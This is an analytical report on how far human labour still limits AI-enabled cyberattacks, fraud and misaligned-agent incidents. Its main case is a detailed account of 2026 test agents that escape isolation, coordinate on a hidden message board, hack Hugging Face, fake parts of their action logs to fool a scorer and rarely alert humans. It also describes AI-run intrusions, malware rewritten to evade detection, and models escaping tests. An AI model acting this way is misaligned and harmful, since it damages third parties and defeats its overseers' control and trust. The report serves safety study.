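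At half an hour per target, approvals for all 30 targets would have taken 15 hours. Anthropic's shorter summary of the case says people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical decision points per "campaign", which seems to mean the attack on a single target. These decisions included whether to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and which data to take.

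The hypothetical hacker who made five 12-minute decisions per intrusion could manage 2,000 intrusions a year. GTG-1002 managed a handful, so approvals can't have been its main constraint. One likely constraint was Claude's unreliability. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic also began banning the group's accounts as soon as it identified them.

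Commentators disagreed about how much of the attack the AI had carried out. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) called the attack "fully automated", which is more than Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted even Anthropic's claim. He told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Anthropic had also published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have used to check its account.

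The critics had good reason to distrust the exact percentage. But their broader doubt that AI could do most of the work in an intrusion looks weaker a year later, because other companies have found attackers dividing the work between people and AI in much the same way.

AI mainly reduced the attention GTG-1002's members had to give their attacks. The group was already well funded and professional, so a lack of skill or people was probably not its main constraint. Less expert attackers needed other kinds of help.

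### Students, spies and a lone hacktivist

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Even the most capable attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no cyberattacks using its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

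GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military, and stole designs from the drone industry. Its AI agents tested whether security products detected its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it passed. Defenders used to gain time by detecting a group's tools, because programmers then had to replace them, but here the agents did much of that work. The human operators chose every target and otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

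GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Hunan, included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organizations and had agents search for unknown flaws in security products around the clock. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen agents also collected public military and government information on a schedule, without supervision.

This case is weak evidence that AI can give two students the capabilities of a spy agency. One of the students had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group's agents looked for targets in many countries, but the group kept its hands-on intrusions to victims inside China.

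The best evidence that AI can replace a team comes from GTG-50029, a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets, think tanks and related organizations in Europe in spring 2026 and got into at least 14. They also built a search engine for personal data with tens of millions of entries, and published services on the dark web where anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement. According to Anthropic, campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but unlike the biology trials, which had control groups, nobody tested what the same person could have done without AI.

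AI also helped criminals who didn't understand the networks they were attacking. Anthropic studied several people whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They gave an agent a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left the details to the agent. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing access to the accounts of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The criminals then had to turn the data into money by selling it or extorting the victims.

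Another criminal group, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, about as many targets as GTG-1002 had, but without state involvement. The group found one method that worked and had it adapted slightly for each company. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, evidently because it thought access to a stronger model was worth a lot of effort, but every attempt failed.

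### From one instruction to no instructions

An agent can also choose its own targets. In a case from the summer of 2026, a hacker connected an agent to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed the session and recovered no instructions from the hacker after the first task. When the agent made no progress with one kind of software, it compared other products and picked a new one to attack, according to UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. In most of Anthropic's cases, people had chosen the targets.

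Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that the agent never fully broke into any target during the autonomous runs, though in minutes it did searches that would have taken a person hours. Across the whole campaign, the hacker attacked more than 460 targets using both automated and manual methods. IT Brew reports that Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, or about 0.65%.

Such a low rate can still be worthwhile if attempts cost almost nothing. At 0.65%, 10,000 attempts would produce about 65 breaches. But some or all of the three successes may have depended on the hacker's manual work. If so, he couldn't get 65 breaches just by leaving the agent to run for longer.

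Google's reports show hackers moving quickly towards full automation. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI. It also described the first case in which AI had probably helped develop a tool to attack a previously unknown software flaw. According to Techzine, criminals had planned to use the tool widely, but Google and the software's maker intervened first.

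In September Google described a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours (ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). Google had still seen no fully autonomous system used against real targets. A group with suspected links to China had tried to develop one with Google's Gemini but did not succeed (SiliconANGLE).

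### What "no human in the loop" leaves out

On 16 November Google announced that Russian-speaking hackers had carried out what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google calls the system exploit_agent. When the maker of a widely used program fixes a flaw, the system identifies the flaw from the fix, writes an attack and launches it against people who haven't yet installed the update.

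Google learned about the system from a server that the hackers had left exposed. The server held stolen data, most of which pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. It also held other hacking tools, so the automated system might not have carried out all of the thefts. Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

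"No human in the loop" describes the intrusion, but people do a good deal of work before and after it. Somebody decided to have such a system and set it up on a server. Somebody also had to pay for or steal access to several AI models for it, as GTG-50029 did by stealing access for a month. A file on the server had instructions for where to enter the keys to the models, and Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment in the file that called the system a "pilot". After the break-in, people presumably still had to decide how to use the stolen data.

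The same file contained an instruction to enter the keys there and not in a chat. That sounds like an AI coding assistant's advice to its user, so AI may have done much of the programming as well.

The argument from human limits depends partly on whether people do a job once or repeat it for every victim. If setting up a system takes 200 hours and the attacks then need no human work, a thousand attacks average 12 minutes of work each. Setup keeps some people from starting but doesn't limit how many attacks the others can run once they finish it.

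Setup is also getting easier. Hackers can download free agent systems that security professionals use to test their own defences. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using one such system since at least August against banks, governments, healthcare providers and others. Anthropic found several groups using public systems that do much of what GTG-1002's software did.

### Who got in first

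People had a larger role in the campaigns described in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which Unit 42 published eight days after Google's announcement. The study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 against organizations in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the attackers divided the work with their AI agents. A person supplied the first access to the victim's system, set the objective and made strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to go after the payment system. The agent explored the network, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and reported back.

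The agents could also recover from failure, which similar systems had done badly at the start of the year. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways to gain more control over a machine after earlier attempts had failed. A second agent moved from one operating system to another without apparent difficulty.

The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was typing and 1.4 seconds after an agent took over, a 17-fold difference. Whole attacks did not necessarily speed up that much. In one, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, an average of one every 10.5 seconds, so it must have had some long pauses. Another campaign lasted 12 days. Still, *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a separate case from September in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours.

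Google's system automated the first break-in, which people had handled in all of Unit 42's campaigns, and Unit 42's agents automated much of the work that follows. An attacker who combined the two would need very little human work between choosing a type of victim and receiving the stolen data. Nothing in either case suggests that combining them would be especially difficult, although agents that perform well at each stage could still fail more often when they have to complete both.

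### How far to trust the reports

Almost all this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security. A security company benefits if customers fear AI attacks. An AI company's motives are more mixed. It doesn't want a reputation for helping criminals, but a report of a sophisticated attack also advertises how capable its model is. After describing GTG-1002, Anthropic argued that defenders should use AI too.

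The companies also publish their most striking cases, as Anthropic did in its September report, so the average attack probably involves more human work than the table suggests.

There could be more automated attacks, and better ones, than anyone has reported. Google found that automated attack systems sacrifice stealth for speed, and in more than half of the campaigns Unit 42 examined, the agents left notes about their reasoning in the victims' systems. Investigators will notice clumsy agents more often than careful ones, and may not recognize a careful one as an AI at all. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer also leaves no record with an AI company.

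Investigators also see more of the AI's work than of the people's. Anthropic sees what users ask Claude, but not the time a hacker spends planning or using other tools. Unit 42 sees the commands that reach a victim's network and sometimes an agent's records, but it can rarely see who was watching. When it recovers only one instruction, people may have given others. People therefore probably did more of the work than the evidence shows, but how much more is unknown.

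But these biases probably don't explain the whole trend. Google's threat team was looking for fully autonomous attacks before it found one, and said in September that it hadn't found any yet. Three companies with different evidence (records of AI use, victims' networks and an attacker's server) all found agents doing work that hackers did by hand two years earlier.

### Whether damage has kept pace

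Good figures for losses from AI-enabled attacks are scarce. The closest thing to a trend is Google's count of zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows about them. Google counted an average of eight a month in 2025, 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August 2026. The August figure is nearly triple the 2025 average, but it covers only one month, and the count includes attacks that didn't use AI. The count also doesn't show how many victims each flaw harmed.

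Counts of attack tools are even less useful. In October 2026, the developers of PHP, software that runs many websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work, and AI had probably written many of them.

Damage may well grow more slowly than the number of attacks. If an attack costs a criminal $5,000 in labour, he would attack only victims likely to bring in more than that. If AI cuts the cost to $500, a victim who would bring in $1,000 becomes worth attacking too. He might then attack ten times as many victims, but his income would rise less than tenfold because most of the new ones would bring in less. Anthropic similarly says that AI lowers attackers' costs while leaving their potential payoffs largely unchanged. The harm to victims could still rise faster than the criminal's income, since an attack on a small clinic might earn him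 little and hurt its patients badly.

No case in the table seems to have done nearly as much damage as NotPetya, which spread by itself and destroyed data. The AI-enabled attackers mostly stole data, and their agents worked through one victim or group of victims at a time. But spying can do harm that can't be measured in money, and Ukraine may not know for years how much harm the theft of its military secrets did.

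Defenders still limit the damage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat team, told Matthews that attackers are mostly exploiting "known, unfixed issues" faster and at a larger scale. Organizations that install updates quickly can stop many of these attacks, whether a person or an AI launches them.

Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously have not consistently done more harm. In several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's September report, a person directed every step.

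## What people still did in AI-enabled fraud, 2023 to 2026

Romance scams take a lot of human attention because someone has to keep talking to each victim for days or months. By 2026 AI could do most of that talking, and one large network of dating apps was using it to do so. People still made the live video calls, handled the money and ran the business. The scam compounds of Southeast Asia also still held hundreds of thousands of workers, partly because forced labour was cheaper than AI.

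### The tasks in a long scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of how work is divided in these scams. It draws on interviews from 2022 to 2025 with five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. Workers message huge numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious, then befriend or romance the rest. Once a victim trusts them, senior staff take over, steer the victim to a fake investment site and invent fees when the victim tries to withdraw money.

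In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. Other operations may divide their staff differently.

| Task | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding victims | Writes adverts and opening messages, sometimes answers the first replies | Choose whom to target, buy accounts and adverts |
| Conversation | Translates and drafts replies, and in some operations runs whole chats | Send most of the messages in compounds |
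| Live calls | Changes the caller's face or voice | Talk on camera |
| Taking and moving money | Drafts demands, analyses accounts | Put pressure on the victim, launder the money |
| Managing staff | Watches screens, translates orders, writes reports | Recruit, train and threaten workers |

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT every day. They mostly copied and pasted text, for instance to translate a message or draft a reply. A few operations were testing ways for one worker to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI running the trust-building stage from start to finish, and insiders said the final stage was too important to leave to a machine because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

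OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a partly automated scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Adverts led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. The conversation continued on Telegram, with some replies automated and others sent by workers using ChatGPT, and then a human "mentor" pressed the victim for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

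AI has also made human workers easier to recruit and monitor. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. One program translates chats in over 100 languages, so bosses can recruit people whatever languages they speak. Another takes random screenshots of workers' computers and uses AI to report on their behaviour. In these cases, AI widened the supply of labour, which eased the limit that the number of available workers places on fraud.

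### The dating-app network

The network in Anthropic's September 2026 report went much further towards replacing people. A studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. If one person could write 1,000 messages in a shift, the studio would have needed about 170 people working every day to match that.

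The targets were in the United States. Each saw a stream of profiles, with about three AI personas for every real person, and could not tell which were which. Messages and matches used up an allowance, which users bought coins to refill. The studio instructed the personas never to admit being automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, played recorded video when no real person was free, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

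The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude couldn't do, and the studio paid them for each call, follow and message. When they chatted with users, a smaller AI model from another company suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one.

The three-to-one ratio counts profiles and therefore understates how much of the conversation AI produced. A small amount of human work probably had a large effect, because one convincing video call could persuade a user that the whole app was genuine.

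The studio also didn't need anyone to talk victims out of their savings, because it earned a little from each conversation. Scam compounds give that job to their most skilled staff. Each of the studio's users probably lost much less than the victim of an investment scam would.

Claude's safeguards did little to stop this. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies. Gressel and colleagues found a similar weakness in three companies' content filters, which correctly identified none of 250 artificial romance-scam conversations because most of what a romance scammer writes is friendly.

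### A trial of AI against people

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win people's trust as well as a human could. For a week, volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they thought were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to deny being an AI. Its software added typing delays and small mistakes, summarized each day's chat for later use, and restarted the conversation after long silences. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteers to install a harmless app.

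Twenty-two of the 32 people who began the main study finished it. On average they trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner.

Those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance depends on how much the two groups overlap. It is about 3% if all four people were among the ten, and about 18% if none were. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app and a puzzle game, which may explain part of the difference.

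The human partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice. But a real scammer divides his attention among dozens of victims, while an AI can run many conversations at once without neglecting any of them. The trial is reasonable evidence that AI could carry out the trust-building stage, at least for a week. It is much weaker evidence about the final stage, because installing a free app is very different from handing over savings.

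### Why the compounds are still full

There is little sign so far that AI has reduced the number of people scam compounds need. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. UN Geneva's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives the office's 2023 estimates of people forced to work in scams as at least 120,000 in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. Because the 2023 estimates cover only two countries and exclude people who weren't forced, comparing them with the 2026 figure can't show how much the workforce has grown.

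Neal Jetton, who leads Interpol's work on cybercrime, said in early 2026 that he hadn't seen AI reduce trafficking into the region, according to The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). He expects the number of "worker bees" to fall over time, but thinks the gangs will still need recruiters, coordinators, people to handle the money and some engineers.

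Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the reason for the delay was that trafficked workers cost less than AI. Compounds also have high fixed costs for housing, guards and managers, and according to The Jakarta Post (2026), forced labour makes them profitable. But the interviews ended in 2025, and AI may since have become cheaper than workers for some tasks.

For now, AI seems to have increased how much each worker can do. Traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil to a compound in Myanmar, and he smuggled out records showing that he had targeted some 50,000 people in a month. He used software built on American AI models and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). He targeted an average of over 1,600 people a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message.

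Police action makes the effect of AI harder to see. The Jakarta Post reports that hundreds of scam centres have closed since January 2026, while DVB cites satellite images showing at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. A fall in the workforce might therefore come from raids rather than automation. Raids could also encourage automation, because software doesn't need a guarded building. Some scammers may already be leaving the compounds. Frank on Fraud's *Scam Models For Solo Pig Butchering Operators Available* describes an advert offering video performers by monthly subscription to people who run romance scams alone.

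### Video calls and borrowed addresses

Some scam compounds advertise for "AI models", who are people hired to talk to victims on live video. They make around a hundred calls a day, often with software that changes their faces, according to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026). The software makes them look like the person in the photographs, but they still have to hold the conversation.

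A job interview in 2025 seems to have worked the same way, with a person apparently answering the questions from behind a false face. Fortune (2025) reports that a recruiter named Liporazzi asked a candidate for remote work to turn on the camera, and the candidate repeatedly claimed it was broken. When the picture appeared, the eyes and mouth were out of step with the speech and the edges of the face were distorted, both signs of a live deepfake.

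Employers worry about such interviews partly because North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign technology companies under false names to earn money for their government. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that those who used Claude seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or communicate professionally without it. Such workers used to need years of training, so AI had made lack of skill much less of an obstacle.

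North Korean remote IT workers still needed helpers in the United States, because employers usually post a laptop to a new employee and AI hadn't given the workers an American address. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* reports that two of these helpers, Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, kept the laptops in their homes and installed software that let the workers log in from abroad. Each received 18 months in prison.

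This is a real human bottleneck, and it gave the police someone to arrest. But a few helpers could support a lot of fraud. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, two other Americans helped run a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 people. It brought in over $5 million.

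### Cost or ceiling

In most fraud, the remaining human work probably affects the criminals' costs more than it limits the total harm. For example, in the division in Myanmar, about 260 of the 300 staff handled the first two stages. If AI took over all their work and the bosses got rid of them, the gang might steal about as much as before with far fewer people. If the bosses moved them into the remaining jobs instead, the gang could steal up to nearly eight times as much (1/0.13), provided it found enough victims.

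That second path depends on how easily a gang can find skilled people it trusts with money for the final stage. A shortage of them could slow the growth of fraud for a while but is unlikely to be a fixed limit, because the work pays well and gangs can train people.

Loss figures don't yet show how much AI has added to fraud. Reported fraud losses in the United States rose from $5.9 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024, according to Di Girolamo, but that period began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Most victims never report their losses. DVB cites an official estimate that losses in 2024, including unreported ones, were nearly $200 billion, about 16 times the reported figure. A change in how many victims report could therefore easily hide the effect of AI or be mistaken for it.

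Widespread fraud is weak evidence that AI is bringing catastrophe closer. A scammer can fail with almost everyone he contacts and still make money, unlike someone making a biological weapon from scarce materials, and his victims complete the last step themselves by sending the money. Fraud also doesn't spread by itself as an epidemic does. The Star cites a conservative estimate that criminal networks running scams and illegal gambling were stealing $64 billion a year worldwide by the end of 2023. That is terrible harm, but it is less than 0.1% of the world's economic output.

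The continued use of human scammers is equally weak evidence that human limits will cap catastrophic misuse. Scam compounds kept people on chat work because their labour was cheap, even though AI could probably have done much of it. AI could not do the work of the video callers and laptop hosts, so criminals paid people to do it. Someone planning mass murder would find it much harder to hire help, at least from people who knew what the work was for.

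## The Hugging Face breach, an attack by AI agents that no person ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The breach is the best real-world evidence on whether a misaligned AI is limited, as criminals are, by the need for human work. The agents carried out the intrusion without human help, but they used OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test.

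Most of what outsiders know comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. It describes what they found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. The three of them had far too much material to read in six days, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

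### From the first note to the alarm

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Some that got stuck began leaving messages for each other in a shared software store. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

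| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | The activity crashes the software store. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the agents' messages, and resumes testing |
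| 8 July | Agents start a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face login credentials that users had exposed online |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 to 21 July | An alert prompts OpenAI to investigate. It links its agents to the breach the next day and says so publicly on 21 July |

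The controls that should have kept the agents inside their test failed. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and took credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

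OpenAI didn't knowingly stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents that stopped on 12 July, but they don't know what it was. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. By the end of 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

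### What the agents were looking for

The agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how to fool an automated scorer. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that such a scorer would check whether they had obtained each task's flag in the intended way. Early accounts said they were trying to steal the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they already had a way to get them. Within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task.

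An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour suggests that about 60 were mainly trying to understand the scorer, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks without the break-in by submitting what they already had.

### The attack and the four bottlenecks

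Lack of skill did not hold these agents back. They found previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems and went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access in several places in under 13 hours. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, was struck by their ability to combine several weaknesses and keep going, though he said they hadn't invented a wholly new method of hacking.

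The agents also had plenty of helpers, whom a human attacker would have to recruit and trust. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase quickly joined in, even though many recognized that the attack was outside their task. The investigators' search found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human what the others were doing, and none of those agents did. This fits the worry that copies of a model share its flaws and can all fail in the same way.

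The attack also needed no human attention. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. A person who spent one minute deciding on each would have needed 293 hours, more than seven working weeks. The agents managed themselves, sometimes badly. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Another announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Hugging Face's staff used AI too, which let them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*.

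Physical reach mattered more. A break-in over the internet needs no laboratory or raw materials, but it does need computers, and the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many of the agents stopped on 12 July. OpenAI could still identify the models and cut off their access, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*. An AI that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

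### What people contributed

People made the attack possible through several decisions that had nothing to do with wanting one.

OpenAI chose to test the agents on ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also gave some agents enough computing power to work for days, and agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

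OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it reports that its usual instructions and software for ChatGPT can make models over 100 times less likely to break into systems during this test. It also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made these estimates itself, after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

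Finally, staff responded late. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the problem about six weeks before the breach, and the company had another chance to stop it after the alert on 27 June.

Different choices at several of these points might have prevented the attack. But the people involved were just doing their jobs, and plenty of companies give AI agents hard tasks and a lot of computing power. These points therefore don't limit such attacks the way the supply of people who want to do harm limits misuse. The incident supports the premise that a misaligned AI doesn't need the scarce human work on which attackers depend, at least for a break-in over the internet.

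The incident is also evidence that attackers can do without most of that work. OpenAI concludes that organizations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyberattacks need continuous human direction or that human attention limits them. It expects attackers to start using groups of agents deliberately soon. A criminal with similar models could order the kind of attack that these agents carried out without being told to.

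### Why so many joined and a few refused

OpenAI names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour: reward hacking, continuing to try when a task looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on each other's goals.

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent broke into where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Training also rewarded persistence, which is useful when a task is hard but can push an agent towards forbidden methods when the task is impossible.

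The unauthorized communication probably came from training agents to work together. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a job using an official messaging tool, and it thinks this taught them to look for other ways to communicate when they didn't have the tool. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became more common.

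Taking on each other's goals made it easier for agents to set their doubts aside. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognized this would be unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and continued.

Some agents declined to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical." OpenAI says others took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. One agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person, and the first apparently obeyed. Both were taking part in the hacking at the time, so their scruples were selective.

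Wijk and colleagues describe one clear case of an agent refusing to take part at all and conclude that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. OpenAI quotes other refusals, but they didn't stop the attack. A person who leaves a criminal gang may deprive it of a needed skill or tell the police, but an agent that refused could do little to hinder hundreds of others unless it warned a human.

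### Misalignment, negligence or obedience

Woodward rejects calling the agents rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whom Nolan interviewed, also thinks the agents kept to their goal and found an unexpected way to pursue it. He considers it more worrying when a model only pretends to pursue the goal it was given.

The August reports make it harder to accept that the agents behaved like tools. The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. Some also put the group's project ahead of their own tasks, volunteering for experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results might help the others. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' records showed clear interest in tampering with the logs of their actions, and about 7% faked small parts of those logs. However, they were nearly always trying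 to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to evade people.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agents were "rogue" if the word means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than having malicious goals. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further, saying that anyone who denies this was a misaligned AI going rogue is missing the point, while granting that the agents were in some sense doing what OpenAI had told them to do.

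Other experts put more blame on OpenAI. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the test did not seem well isolated or well monitored. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, considered such testing normal but thought the company should have cut the test off from the outside world.

Negligence and misalignment are compatible explanations for the breach. Poor isolation explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it. They used means their developer didn't want, which is misalignment as defined here. It is milder than what Greenblatt calls "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically works against its developers.

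### Other escapes from tests

The breach followed other escapes by AI models in 2026. In April Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of a closed test environment and emailed a researcher, though researchers had told it to try to escape. In May OpenAI reported that an internal model had got round its restrictions to post test results on a public website instead of in the company's chat system. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

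After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

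The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the targets were real and kept attacking. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but rejected it, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It had first tried to get a phone number to open the account it needed. When it couldn't raise the money, it found an email provider that didn't require a number. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

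Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is fair for the runs in which Claude believed it was in a simulation, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after realizing it was attacking a real company.

### The legal response

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales but exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states told the company to preserve documents.

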